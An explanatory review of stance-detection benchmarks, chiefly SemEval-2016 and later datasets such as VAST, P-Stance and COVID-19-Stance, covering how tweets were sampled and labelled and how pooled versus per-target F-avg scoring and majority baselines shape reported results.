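# Stance detection as a test of language models: what the benchmarks measure and how ambiguous labels limit the conclusions

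## What stance detection asks a model to do

Stance detection is the task of deciding from a text whether its author supports a named target, opposes it, or does neither. The target may be a politician, a policy, a movement, a product or a claim in the news. Researchers in natural language processing have worked on the task since the mid-2000s, first with political debates and later mostly with posts on Twitter. They measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts and targets that people have already labelled. The label that a benchmark treats as correct is called the gold label.

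Other fields rely on stance labels. Opinion researchers want to measure public attitudes from social media, which is cheaper and faster than running surveys. Rumour checkers use the stance of other posts toward a claim as a clue to whether the claim is true. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2021), a survey of the field, describes this application. Researchers who study the political leanings of AI models need stance labels for the models' answers, because counting how often a chatbot sides with a policy requires deciding which answers side with it. All of these uses combine many labels into a broader claim, so a systematic error in the labels carries over into that claim. A high benchmark score is reassuring only if it reflects what writers convey about targets, and a model can also score well by reproducing the labellers' habits.

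### A text, a target and a label

Written as a function, the task takes two inputs and returns one of three values:

stance(text, target) ∈ {favor, against, neither}

Aldayel and Magdy also let a system use the author's profile or network as input, but most benchmarks supply only the text. The target is an easy input to overlook, and *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) discusses three tweets that make its role clear.

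One tweet reads "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" For the target "legalization of abortion", its label is *favor*. The tweet never mentions abortion, so a reader has to infer the stance. The writer objects to treating pregnant women as vessels, the rights in question presumably include the right to end a pregnancy, and someone who argues this way probably wants abortion to be legal. If the target is "pro-life movement" instead, the label for the same tweet is *against*. A system that sees only the tweet must give the same answer for both targets, so it gets at least one wrong.

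When one target is the plain negation of another, flipping the label follows logically. Hasan and Ng (2013), in *Stance Classification of Ideological Debates*, used such a rule to convert forum posts: a "yes" to "Abortion should be banned" became a label of *against* for abortion. The connection is looser when a target is a movement. Somebody may want abortion to be legal and have no view of the people who campaign against it, so the flip in the incubators example also depends on how opinions usually correlate in American politics.

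The next tweet is "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", with Donald Trump as the target. The tweet gives an opinion of Bush, so to infer the author's stance on Trump, a reader needs to know that Trump was in the same lineup and understand that "only" implies the other candidates are not sane. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that the author is probably unfavourable to Trump. About a third of the tweets in their data express an opinion about something other than the target.

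A neutral stance needs evidence, just as a favourable one does. The tweet "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses", with Clinton as the target, gives evidence of a middling view, so a reader can infer that its author is neutral. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reprints a tweet about gender research helping nursing researchers to develop theoretical frameworks as an example of the label *none* for the target "feminist movement". The tweet's author may be a committed feminist or an opponent of feminism, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

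Annotators for the SemEval-2016 competition, in which research teams ran their systems on these tweets, could choose either "neutral" or "no clue". Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) report in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* that annotators chose "neutral" for fewer than 1 percent of the items, and that the organisers merged the two options into a single label, *neither*. The merger lost almost no information about these tweets, but *neither* nearly always means "cannot tell", so the share of *neither* labels does not measure the share of neutral people.

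The definitions also settle some cases by rule. *Favor* covers tweets that support the target, criticise its opponents, or echo someone else's support. Under the full instructions, an echo counts as *favor* even when the annotator cannot infer the tweeter's own stance. A tweet that passes on a quotation praising the target is therefore labelled *favor* whatever the poster thinks, and a model that labels it correctly has learnt this rule.

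### Tone and private belief

Sentiment analysis, a neighbouring task, classifies the language of a text as positive, negative or neutral. In its basic form it needs no target, so it can label "I am happy" positive even though the sentence expresses no stance. Sentiment and stance can easily differ. "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", an example from Aldayel and Magdy, is negative in tone but favourable to Clinton. Somasundaran and Wiebe (2010) collected online debates about universal healthcare for *Recognizing Stances in Ideological On-Line Debates*. In these debates, an angry opponent of universal healthcare called government a disease, and an angry supporter attacked greedy insurance companies.

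Sentiment and stance were also only weakly associated in the SemEval tweets. Aldayel and Magdy found that 60 percent of the tweets about atheism were positive in tone, while 63 percent opposed atheism. For the target "climate change is a real concern", half the tweets were negative in tone and 59 percent agreed with the target. Across the whole dataset, Cramér's V for sentiment and stance was 0.12, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

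Stance also differs from what the author privately believes. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude, which is the private evaluation itself. Linguists emphasize the public side even more. The studies in *Stancetaking in Discourse* (edited by Englebretson, 2007) treat stancetaking as a public act within an interaction. The linguist John Du Bois holds that a speaker who takes a stance evaluates an object, positions herself, and aligns with or against other people, all at once. If he is right, annotators who see a tweet without its conversation are missing part of its stance.

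Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared readers' judgements of Twitter users' stances with what the users reported about themselves. They had tweets from 1,129 people who had also answered surveys relating to Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. Five of the researchers read the tweets and judged whether each user was pro, anti or neutral. Excluding neutral cases and judgements in which the annotator had no confidence, judgements that a user was pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown matched the survey answers more than 90 percent of the time. The annotators recognised almost none of the people who were neutral in the survey.

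Some of that gap comes from the survey. On lockdowns, the researchers counted respondents as neutral if their average answer fell anywhere between strong approval and strong disapproval. This group made up 37 percent of respondents, and many of them presumably leaned one way. Tweets and survey answers also came from different dates, and people misreport their views. The finding still counts against replacing polls with tweets, because the people in the middle nearly disappear in the tweet data. A SemEval-style gold label records what readers inferred about an author from one text, so a benchmark score directly measures only agreement with those readers.

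### Labels from debates

Stance detection took the labels *for* and *against* from debates, where speakers take sides openly and researchers do not have to annotate each side by hand. *Get out the vote* (Thomas, Pang and Lee, 2006) used 3,857 speech segments from debates in the US House of Representatives and labelled each one with the speaker's vote on the bill, yea or nay. The paper noted that a speech in support of a bill need not match the speaker's actual opinion, given grandstanding and backroom deals. Somasundaran and Wiebe, and later Hasan and Ng, used websites where people tag their own posts with a side. None of these datasets had a third label for a whole speech or post. Researchers needed one when they turned to tweets, because people who tweet have not joined a debate and may mention a politician without taking a side.

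Readers cannot always tell from a post which side its writer has declared. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Cats Rule and Dogs Drool!*, showed annotators 1,320 posts from a debating site, with nine annotators per post, without the surrounding thread. The annotators picked the poster's chosen side for 78 percent of the posts. They did worse on rebuttals (73 percent) than on other posts (87 percent), which fits the linguists' view that stance depends partly on the exchange. When nearly all the annotators agreed on the side the poster had not chosen, the poster had either clicked the wrong side or was attacking a single argument rather than its conclusion. The author and the readers can therefore label the same text differently without either being careless.

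### Systems and test settings

Three kinds of system recur in the research. The first, a classifier on word features, lists the words and word fragments in a text and learns from labelled examples how much each one counts toward each label. Mohammad and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on sequences of one to three words and of two to five characters. This approach works because the sides use different words. Somasundaran and Wiebe note that in an abortion debate, someone who brings up "child" and "life" is more likely to be an opponent, and someone who brings up "woman" and "choice" a supporter. Mohammad and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each target, so the target's name was not an input.

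A fine-tuned encoder starts from a neural network such as BERT, which has learnt from large amounts of ordinary text to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. Researchers then train it further on labelled stance examples, usually feeding in the text and the target together. A prompted language model, such as one of the GPT series, receives a plain-language description of the task and writes out an answer. Its weights do not change, so its answer depends on its earlier training and the prompt.

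The difficulty of a test depends on what the system has seen beforehand. In-target testing uses the same targets for training and testing, so a classifier might learn from labelled tweets about Clinton and then label new tweets about Clinton. Cross-target testing uses one target for training and a related one for testing, so somebody must know in advance which targets are related. Allaway and McKeown (2023), in *Zero-shot stance detection*, prefer a setting that requires only that the test target be absent from the training data. They adapted the SemEval tweets to this setting by withholding one of the six targets at a time and training on the other five.

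"Zero-shot" has a second meaning for prompted models. In Allaway and McKeown's setting, a classifier tested zero-shot on Trump has still been trained on more than 3,500 labelled tweets about other targets. A zero-shot prompt gives a language model no labelled examples for any target, but the model's training data very probably included a great deal of text about Trump.

### Precision, recall and F1

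Suppose a test contains 100 tweets about one target, and a model answers as follows.

| Label | Gold labels | Model's answers | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| favor | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| against | 60 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| neither | 20 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Precision is the share of the model's answers for a label that are correct. The model answered *favor* 25 times and was right 15 times, so its precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of the gold labels that the model found, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Accuracy here is 72 percent. The SemEval-2016 score, F-avg, is the mean of the F1 scores for *favor* and *against*, here 0.73. Macro-F1, the mean over all three labels, is lower, at 0.66, because the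 model is weak on *neither*. Papers often multiply these scores by 100.

Mohammad and colleagues used F-avg to measure how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They used human sentiment labels for the tweets to rule out errors in sentiment classification. For each target, they mapped positive to *favor* and negative to *against*, or the reverse, whichever scored better. This method scored 57.2 over the whole test set, while the support vector machine on words and characters scored 69.0. Part of the gap arises because only about 7 percent of the test tweets were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, so the method assigned *favor* or *against* to many tweets that annotators had marked *neither*.

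The word classifier also did poorly on tweets like the one about Jeb Bush. A version with one extra feature, whether the tweet names the target, scored 75.0 on tweets whose opinion was about the target and 43.0 on tweets whose opinion was about something else. Always choosing the most common label for each target would have scored 41.3 on the second group.

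## The SemEval-2016 tweets: selection, labelling and scoring

The word classifier's scores come from a single dataset, the 4,870 tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected and labelled for SemEval-2016. A program that gives the same answer for every tweet about a given target scores 65.2 on the main test, while the winning team scored 67.8. The gap is small partly because of how the organisers picked the tweets, but more because of how they averaged the results.

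### From hashtags to tweets

The organisers fixed the targets before collecting tweets, rather than drawing tweets at random and working out afterwards what each one was about. As Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues explain in *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, annotators struggle to judge stance in a debate they do not know, and stance classifiers often need separate labelled examples for each target. The organisers chose six targets that people often discussed on Twitter at the time: atheism, "climate change is a real concern", the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion, and Donald Trump. Competing teams received labelled training tweets for the first five (Task A) and none for Trump (Task B).

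The organisers also avoided random sampling because most tweets take no detectable side on a given target, and they did not want a collection in which 99 percent of the labels were *neither*. They searched by hashtag instead. For each target they drew up a short list of hashtags that signalled support (e.g. #Hillary4President), opposition (e.g. #HillNo) or only the topic (e.g. #Hillary2016). They found no hashtag that people used mainly to express concern about climate change, and many of the *favor* tweets for that target came from hashtags that only named the topic.

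The search returned about two million tweets. The organisers discarded retweets and tweets with links, and kept only those with the hashtag at the end, which left about 1.7 million. From these they took equal numbers for each kind of hashtag, up to 1,000 tweets per target. The mix of labels in the dataset therefore reflects the sampling and doesn't measure how common each stance was on Twitter.

Before annotation, the organizers deleted the hashtag they had used to find each tweet, because it would have revealed the stance. One tweet originally ended with #HillNo. Without that tag, it reads "Benghazi must be answered for #Jeb16" and doesn't name Clinton. To infer that the tweet opposes her, a reader has to know that her critics blamed her for the deadly 2012 attack on American diplomats in Benghazi, and that Jeb Bush was running for president.

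Other hashtags, such as #Jeb16, stayed in the tweets. Mohammad and colleagues later searched the training tweets for remaining tags that occurred at least five times and appeared with one stance more than 60 percent of the time. They found 70, including #Benghazi in tweets against Clinton and #prayer in tweets against atheism. Some of these tags carry little information, because 60 percent is a low threshold when 59 percent of the atheism training tweets were *against* anyway. Still, a classifier could learn a fair number of cues from the tags without interpreting the tweets.

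The deleted hashtags also allow a rough check on the labels, because tweeters chose them themselves. In the test set, 555 tweets originally had a tag for or against the target, and the tag matched the gold label in 68.3 percent of them. Some mismatches arise because people use a slogan to mock it or to reach its supporters. Others arise because annotators did not see the tag, which was needed to identify the tweeter's stance. The match rate cannot be used to tell how common each cause is. When Mohammad and colleagues added tweets labelled only by hashtag to the training data, the classifier's F-avg fell from 69.1 to 66.0, although its score for Clinton rose from 60.2 to 64.7. They suggest that the extra labels were noisy and came in different proportions from the manual ones.

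### The questionnaire

At least eight workers living in the United States labelled each tweet through CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site. They saw the target and the text but not the author's profile or the conversation. They chose the option that was "most likely to be true" about the tweeter's stance, so they only had to make a best guess. On the competition's web page, SemEval's *Task 6*, the organisers illustrate this with a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane candidate for 2016, where the target is Clinton. They concede that someone could like both Bush and Clinton, but say the task is to pick what is more probable.

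A worker could choose *favor* for any of five reasons:

- The tweet openly supports the target.
- It supports a person or cause on the target's side.
- It attacks somebody or something else in a way that implies support for the target.
- It takes no side on anything, but some piece of information in it gives the tweeter away.
- It passes on another person's favourable view, and the tweeter's own view is unclear.

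The reasons for choosing *against* are the same with the stance reversed. Workers recorded only the option they chose, not their reason, so a tweet that openly declares a stance gets the same label as one that quotes a headline or requires a long chain of inference. A model that labels such a tweet correctly may have relied on any of the five reasons or on none of them.

Some labels depend on several steps of inference. Lai, Hernández Farías and colleagues (2017), in *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump*, reprint a training tweet that supports Bernie Sanders "because he's not a liar". It is labelled *against* for the target Clinton because Sanders was her rival for the Democratic nomination. Another tweet in the Clinton set says "I don't want to be appointed to an Ambassador post" and mentions nobody. Lai and colleagues connect it to Chris Stevens, the ambassador who died in Benghazi.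 A third refers to Clinton only indirectly, saying "I think I am going to vote for Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife". About 30 percent of the Clinton tweets contain neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", and about 65 percent of the abortion tweets contain none of "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

To catch careless workers, the organisers answered about 5 percent of the items themselves and mixed them in with the rest. Workers were told immediately when they got one of these wrong, and could not continue if their accuracy on them fell below 70 percent. Mohammad and colleagues note that these check questions also served as examples for the annotators. This is sensible quality control, but it means the workers' agreement with each other is partly agreement with the organisers, because anyone who arrived with a different idea of what counts as *against* either adjusted or left.

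Workers also said whether each tweet expresses an opinion about the target, an opinion about something else, or no opinion. Their answers explain much of the pattern in the scores.

### The 60 percent rule

Mohammad and colleagues kept a tweet only if at least 60 percent of its annotators chose the same stance label, after merging "neutral" with "no clue". With eight annotators, this required five votes. They call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", a compromise between confidence in the labels and loss of data. The filter raised raw agreement from 73.1 percent to 81.9 percent.

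Mohammad and colleagues give three different figures for the share of tweets they removed: 28 percent in their journal article, about 25 percent in the dataset paper and about 20 percent in slides for a talk. None of these figures fits easily with the sampling they describe. If they annotated at most 1,000 tweets per target and kept 4,870 in total, they removed no more than 19 percent. They kept 984 tweets about Clinton, so they would have removed fewer than 2 percent of the tweets about her. Perhaps they annotated more tweets than they report for some targets.

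The benchmark leaves out the tweets that annotators disagreed about most. Mohammad and colleagues say the removed tweets include some that were hard to judge and some that workers had annotated badly. Removing the bad annotations makes the test more reliable, but removing the hard tweets makes it easier than detecting stance on Twitter, where tweets aren't filtered by whether eight annotators agree about them.

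The surviving labels are not necessarily unanimous either. A tweet with five votes for *against* and three for *neither* gets the same *against* label as a tweet with all eight votes for *against*. Mohammad, in *The SemEval-2016 Stance Dataset*, provides the individual workers' answers for download, so researchers can recover the split. Agreement among readers also doesn't establish what the author thought. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed 31.7 percent of the labels on 491 of the surviving tweets after reading other posts by the same users.

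### The class balance

The organisers sorted the Task A tweets by date and used the first 70 percent for training (2,914 tweets) and the last 30 percent for testing (1,249 tweets). This split resembles real use, where a system trained on old tweets has to label new ones, but it also made the test set more one-sided than the training set. The share of atheism tweets labelled *against* rises from 59 percent in training to 73 percent in testing, and the share of climate tweets labelled *favor* rises from 54 to 73 percent.

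The published percentages for each target translate into these counts for the test set:

| Target | Tweets | favor | against | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 220 | 32 | 160 | 28 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 169 | 123 | 11 | 35 |
| Feminist movement | 285 | 58 | 183 | 44 |
| Hillary Clinton | 295 | 45 | 172 | 78 |
| Legalization of abortion | 280 | 46 | 189 | 45 |
| All five | 1,249 | 304 | 715 | 230 |

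The "total" row for the test set is wrong in both the journal article and *Detecting Stance in Tweets And Analyzing its Interaction with Sentiment* (Sobhani, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, 2016). It gives 23.1 percent *favor*, 51.8 percent *against* and 25.1 percent *neither*, but the rows for the separate targets add up to 24, 57 and 18 percent, which agrees with the competition paper apart from rounding. The same rows also reproduce the published baseline scores.

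Tweets about climate lean heavily *favor*, while those about the other four targets lean heavily *against*. Climate has only 11 *against* tweets in the test set and about 15 in the training set, so a system has very few examples of opposition to learn from, and half of its climate score depends on those 11 test tweets. When Xiao and colleagues re-annotated part of the dataset, some classes had so few tweets left that they reported accuracy instead of F-avg.

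### How the score works

F-avg, the mean of the F1 scores for *favor* and *against*, is easier to work out by hand with F1 written in counts. F1 equals twice the number of correct answers for a label, divided by the number of times the system gave that label plus the number of times the label is the gold one:

F1 = 2 × correct / (answers + gold labels)

A correct *neither* answer adds nothing to either F1 score. The organisers treated *neither* tweets like irrelevant documents in a search. They reasoned that a random tweet seldom reveals a stance on a chosen target, so a system could get high accuracy on such data by always answering *neither*. Mistakes on these tweets still affect the score, because answering *against* for a *neither* tweet lowers the system's precision, and therefore its F1, for *against*.

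F-avg penalises errors on *neither* tweets only mildly, though. A system that labelled every *favor* and *against* tweet in the test set correctly but answered *against* for all 230 *neither* tweets would have an F1 of 100 for *favor* and 86 for *against*, giving an F-avg of 93. Its macro-F1, which averages over all three labels, would be 62. This system would badly mislead a researcher who wanted to know how many people on Twitter oppose a policy, because it would count everyone without a visible view as an opponent.

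There are two ways to combine the five targets. The official score, which Mohammad and colleagues call F-microT, pools all 1,249 answers and computes one F1 for *favor* and one for *against*. They also report F-macroT, for which they compute F-avg separately for each target and take the plain average of the results. The majority baseline differs by 25 points between the two measures.

### The majority baseline

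The majority baseline labels every tweet about a target with whichever of *favor* and *against* is more common for that target. It labels all 220 atheism tweets *against*, which is correct for 160 of them. Its F1 for *against* is 2 × 160 / (220 + 160), or 84.2. It never uses *favor*, so its F1 for *favor* is 0, and the mean of the two is 42.1. Its scores on the other four targets are similar, between 36.8 and 42.1, because a constant label always gives an F1 of 0 for the other label. The average over the five targets is 40.1.

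Pooling the targets changes this. The baseline predicts *against* for all 1,080 tweets on four of the targets and is right on 704. The pooled test set has 715 *against* tweets, so F1 for *against* is 2 × 704 / (1,080 + 715), or 78.4%. On climate, the baseline predicts *favor* for all 169 tweets and is right on 123. The pooled set has 304 *favor* tweets, so F1 for *favor* is 2 × 123 / (169 + 304), or 52.0%. The mean of the two scores is 65.2%.

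The same answers produce both the 40.1 and the pooled score of 65.2. In the pooled score, the program's easy *favor* answers on climate make up for the *favor* tweets it misses on the other targets. If it answered *against* on climate too, its pooled score would be 36.4. The fact that climate tweets mostly agree with the target therefore adds almost 29 points.

The program also scores higher because the later tweets are more one-sided than the earlier ones. It would score about 54 on the training set, so roughly 11 points of the published baseline come from this shift in the balance of labels.

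### What the competing systems scored

Nineteen teams entered Task A. The winner, MITRE, first trained a recurrent neural network, which processes text word by word, to predict hashtags in a large collection of unlabelled tweets. It then trained the network further on the labelled tweets. The runner-up, pkudblab, used a convolutional network, which detects informative short stretches of text, and scored within half a point of MITRE without using any extra tweets. The organisers' baseline, a classifier based on word and character sequences, scored higher than every team.

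The table compares these with the majority baseline and the sentiment oracle, which converts human sentiment labels into stance labels using the best mapping for each target. All scores are F-avg.

| Target | Majority | Sentiment oracle | Word classifier | MITRE | pkudblab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 42.1 | 65.8 | 65.2 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Climate change | 42.1 | 34.3 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 52.7 |
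| Feminist movement | 39.1 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| Hillary Clinton | 36.8 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| Legalization of abortion | 40.3 | 41.3 | 66.4 | 57.3 | 61.1 |
| Average of the five | 40.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
| Pooled (official) | 65.2 | 57.2 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |

Only five of the 19 teams beat the majority baseline on the official pooled score, but 18 did when scores were averaged over targets. Similarly, a version of the organisers' classifier that used only single words scored 63.3 pooled, two points below the baseline, but averaged 52.9 over the targets, almost 13 points above it. The systems did learn something from the tweets, but the pooled comparison makes it look like almost nothing because the baseline gets most of its pooled score from the balance of labels.

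The ranking of the systems also depends on the averaging. By target average, MITRE drops from first to third among the teams, and pkudblab narrowly beats the organisers' classifier. pkudblab's lead comes entirely from climate, where the 11 *against* tweets carry half the weight in the score, so it is hardly more reliable than the official ranking. Fourteen of the 19 teams did worse on climate than a program that always answers *favor*. Most teams, however, had tuned their systems for the pooled score and might have built them differently for another.

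Whether the sentiment oracle beats the baseline also depends on the measure. It is eight points below on the pooled score and 13 points above on the target average. Its mappings were chosen to maximise the target average, which puts it at some disadvantage on the pooled score. The results for individual targets are more informative. On atheism and Clinton, predicting stance from a tweet's sentiment works better than the winning neural network. On abortion, sentiment barely helps, scoring 41.3 against a baseline of 40.3, while the word classifier achieves its best result on any target, 66.4.

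This is striking because abortion tweets so often leave the target unnamed, so a human reader has to infer the connection from talk of babies, women or rights. A classifier trained only on abortion tweets doesn't need to make that inference, since every tweet it is given is about that target and the two sides use different words. It can learn that certain words go with *against* without any representation of what legalization is. When the organisers trained a single classifier on all five targets, the pooled score fell from 69.0 to 62.1, despite far more training data. The words that mark a side on abortion do not carry over to Clinton. Only climate improved, by about five points, which the organisers think is because the other targets supplied examples of opposition.

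Extra features changed the scores little. Sobhani and colleagues added word embeddings, numerical representations that place words with similar uses close together, and reached a pooled score of 70.3. Adding sentiment word lists as well lowered the pooled score to 69.8 but raised the target average from 59.1 to 59.2. Differences this small are weak evidence about which system understands stance better.

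Knowing which way people lean on each target therefore helps a system's score most, followed by knowing the vocabulary of the two camps. Both are real knowledge about stance on Twitter before the 2016 election, but a system can have both and still be unable to work out what a particular writer's remark implies about a target. Examples like the Jeb Bush tweet are meant to test that ability.

### Opinions about something else

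The organisers deliberately included such tweets in the dataset, and the workers' answers about the focus of each opinion make it possible to score them separately. The word classifier's F-avg fell from 75.0 on the other tweets to 43.0 on these.

That 32-point fall overstates how much harder the inference is, because the majority baseline, which makes no inferences, falls nearly as far, from 71.2 to 41.3. The two groups of tweets have very different proportions of each label. Across all six targets, the published percentages imply that tweets with an opinion about the target are about 40 percent *favor* and 60 percent *against*, with only about a dozen *neither* tweets among some 2,860. Tweets with an opinion about something else are about 58 percent *neither*, 39 percent *against* and 3 percent *favor*, so a program that assigns *neither* too rarely or never is bound to do badly on them.

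The questionnaire allowed indirect evidence for both *favor* and *against*, but 28 percent of the *against* tweets express an opinion about something other than the target, compared with 5 percent of the *favor* tweets. People in this sample often showed opposition by praising a rival or an opposing cause, but rarely showed support by attacking one. If the test set has the same proportions, around 15 of its *favor* tweets express an opinion about something else, and half of the 43.0 depends on them. The team JU_NLP had the highest score on tweets about something else, 49.3, but finished fourteenth overall, and its score may be luck because so few of these tweets are labelled *favor*.

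A fairer comparison uses the classifier's gain over the baseline within each group. In the pooled score, it gains 3.8 points on tweets about the target and 1.7 on the others. In the target average, it gains 18.4 and 9.3. By both measures, the gain is about half as large on tweets whose opinion concerns something else. The classifier does learn something from these tweets, although this is easy to miss in the pooled scores of 43.0 and 41.3.

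Mohammad and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier to predict sentiment, which serves as a control. The classifier scored 78.9 on tweets about the target and 79.0 on tweets about something else, so the two groups are about equally easy to classify for sentiment. The difficulty arises when a system has to infer a stance on one thing from an opinion about another.

### Trump, without labelled examples

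In Task B, teams had to label 707 tweets about Trump. They received about 78,000 unlabelled tweets about him but no labelled ones to learn from. The gold labels were 21 percent *favor*, 42 percent *against* and 37 percent *neither*, and a baseline that always answered *against* scored 29.7. The organisers' classifier, trained on the other five targets, which included atheism and abortion, scored 28.4, so that training gave it no advantage over the baseline.

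The best of the nine teams, pkudblab, scored 56.3. It used keyword rules to label the unlabelled tweets as for or against Trump, trained a convolutional network on the result, and used further rules to decide when to answer *neither*. It beat the baseline by 26.6 points, ten times the winning margin in Task A, although Task B was supposed to be harder. Most of the difference in margins comes from the baseline, which is low in Task B only because it gives the same answer for every tweet about the single target and so scores zero F1 on the other stance. In Task A, the climate tweets raised that second F1.

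On tweets in the Trump set, pkudblab scored 67.2 when the opinion expressed was about Trump and 25.8 when it was about something else. Always answering *against* scored 25.5 on the second group. The system's keyword rules had evidently helped the network recognise praise and abuse of Trump, but they were almost no help with opinions about something else, such as a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane candidate.

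## The later benchmarks and what each one changed

Trump was the only SemEval-2016 target for which systems had no labelled examples, so Task B showed little about how they handle unfamiliar targets in general. Later benchmarks cover more targets, longer texts, whole conversations and other languages. Some also define "support" differently, and the benchmarks vary widely in how they treat texts that take no side.

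### Thousands of targets

Allaway and McKeown released VAST (Varied Stance Topics) in 2020 to test models on many unfamiliar targets at once. Its texts are reader comments from the *New York Times* section "Room for Debate", taken from an older collection that gave each comment a position sentence, such as "Medical websites are healthful". A program extracted a noun phrase from the sentence, here "medical websites", as the target. Three crowd workers then read each comment, listed the topics it was about and judged its stance toward the extracted target. They could replace a target that made no sense.

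This produced 5,634 targets, and the typical target has one example. The training, development and test sets together contain 18,545 comment-target pairs. Of the 759 targets in the test set, 600 never occur in training, and only 96 of those 600 are worded much like a training target (e.g. "tax policy" and "taxation policy"). A classifier therefore can't learn a separate vocabulary for each target, which the SemEval word classifier could do for abortion.

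VAST also pairs many comments with several targets. In one comment, the writer calls it madness that Americans are even debating whether more guns would make society safer. The gold labels are *con* for "guns" and *pro* for "gun control". Allaway and McKeown tested their BERT-based network on 952 examples whose comments have both *pro* and *con* labels. The network correctly labeled 54.7 percent of these examples and 72.5 percent of the rest.

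The training labels are less reliable than the test labels. About half of the training examples use topics that workers listed but did not label, and these topics inherited the label for the main target. One comment criticises home schooling for weakening public schools. Its label for "home schoolers" is *con*, and "public schools" inherited the same label although the writer is defending them. Allaway and McKeown kept inherited labels out of the test set.

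### Neutral examples from random pairs

People who comment on a debate nearly always take a side, and the crowd workers supplied only 350 neutral examples. Allaway and McKeown generated the rest with a program. For about half of the pairs that workers had judged directly, it matched the comment with a random target from elsewhere in the dataset, rejecting any target that shared a word with the topics already recorded for that comment. The program then labelled the new pair *neutral* without anyone reading it. This step added 3,984 examples, more than 90% of all the neutral ones.

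In one of these pairs, the comment argues that marijuana is less dangerous than alcohol, and the target is "israel". Anyone can label it correctly just by noticing that the comment has nothing to do with Israel, so the pair tests relevance rather than stance. Labelling would require judging stance if the comment discussed the target without taking a side. VAST has a few such comments, including one about women's colleges. Allaway and McKeown note that these examples are rarer and harder.

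A program that recognised every unrelated pair and answered *pro* to everything else would get a macro-F1 of about 56 without distinguishing support from opposition. The best model in the 2020 paper scored 66.5. The published counts imply that about a third of the test examples are neutral and that the rest divide fairly evenly between *pro* and *con*, so the program's F1 would be 100 for *neutral*, about 67 for *pro* and 0 for *con*.

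The scores of the trained models support this. Allaway and McKeown report F1 for *pro*, for *con* and for the average of all three labels, from which F1 for *neutral* can be calculated. On unseen targets, reading the comment and target together instead of encoding them separately raised BERT's F1 from 44 to 85 for *neutral*, from 41 to 55 for *pro* and from 51 to 58 for *con*. Two thirds of the gain in macro-F1 therefore came from *neutral*, where the target is needed mainly to check that the comment is about it.

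### New tweets in the SemEval mould

Other researchers kept closer to SemEval's method of fixed targets and hashtag searches. Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021), in *P-Stance*, collected tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders during the 2020 presidential race. To get texts that require more reading, they discarded tweets of fewer than ten words. The remaining tweets average 30 words, compared with 17 in SemEval-2016. They also went further in removing giveaway hashtags, deleting them from the ends of tweets and neutralising those inside a sentence, so that #NeverBernie became #Bernie.

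Three crowd workers labelled each of 30,000 tweets as *favor*, *against*, *none* or "I don't know". The workers had trouble agreeing on *none*, so Li and colleagues dropped that label, and the final dataset has 21,574 tweets, all labelled *favor* or *against*. The two labels are fairly balanced for each politician, and the main score is the average F-avg across the three politicians. A program that always gives the more common label would score about 35 here, whereas it scored 65.2 on the pooled SemEval test.

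Because P-Stance has no neutral label, a classifier trained on it must assign a side to every tweet, including one that merely reports where Biden spoke. Testing a three-way classifier on two-way data is also awkward. *OpenStance* (2022) describes a workaround for *Perspectrum*, a dataset built from debating websites that also lacks neutral examples. The workaround counts an answer as "support" whenever the probability of "oppose" is below one third. A model that gives "neutral" nearly all the probability is therefore credited with detecting support whenever the gold label is "support".

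In *Stance Detection in COVID-19 Tweets*, Glandt, Khanal and colleagues (2021) aimed to measure views of pandemic policy. Their dataset, COVID-19-Stance, has 6,133 tweets from 2020 about four targets: Anthony Fauci, closed schools, stay-at-home orders and face masks. Three crowd workers answered the SemEval questionnaire for each tweet, and the dataset includes only tweets where at least two agreed on the stance. The labels *in favor*, *against* and *neither* therefore mean nearly the same as in SemEval-2016, and the dataset mainly tests whether a method still works on new subjects.

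Judging stance on some of those subjects requires knowing which opinions tend to go together. One tweet reads "I believe in SCIENCE. I wear a mask for YOUR PROTECTION" and ends with a hashtag for Joe Biden. It never mentions Fauci, but its label for him is *in favor*. In 2020, that was a good guess about an American who wrote such a tweet, but it was based on the writer's apparent political camp. Someone who didn't know that masks and Fauci had become partisan issues would have little reason to make it.

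Glandt and colleagues drew these tweets from a pool in which every tweet carried a hashtag for or against the target, then removed the hashtags at the end of each tweet. Workers labelled 36 percent of the final tweets *neither*, and the share ranged from 20 percent for masks to 57 percent for stay-at-home orders. As with SemEval's deleted tags, many people who wrote the *neither* tweets had presumably taken a side in a hashtag that the workers could not see, so the label describes only the remaining text.

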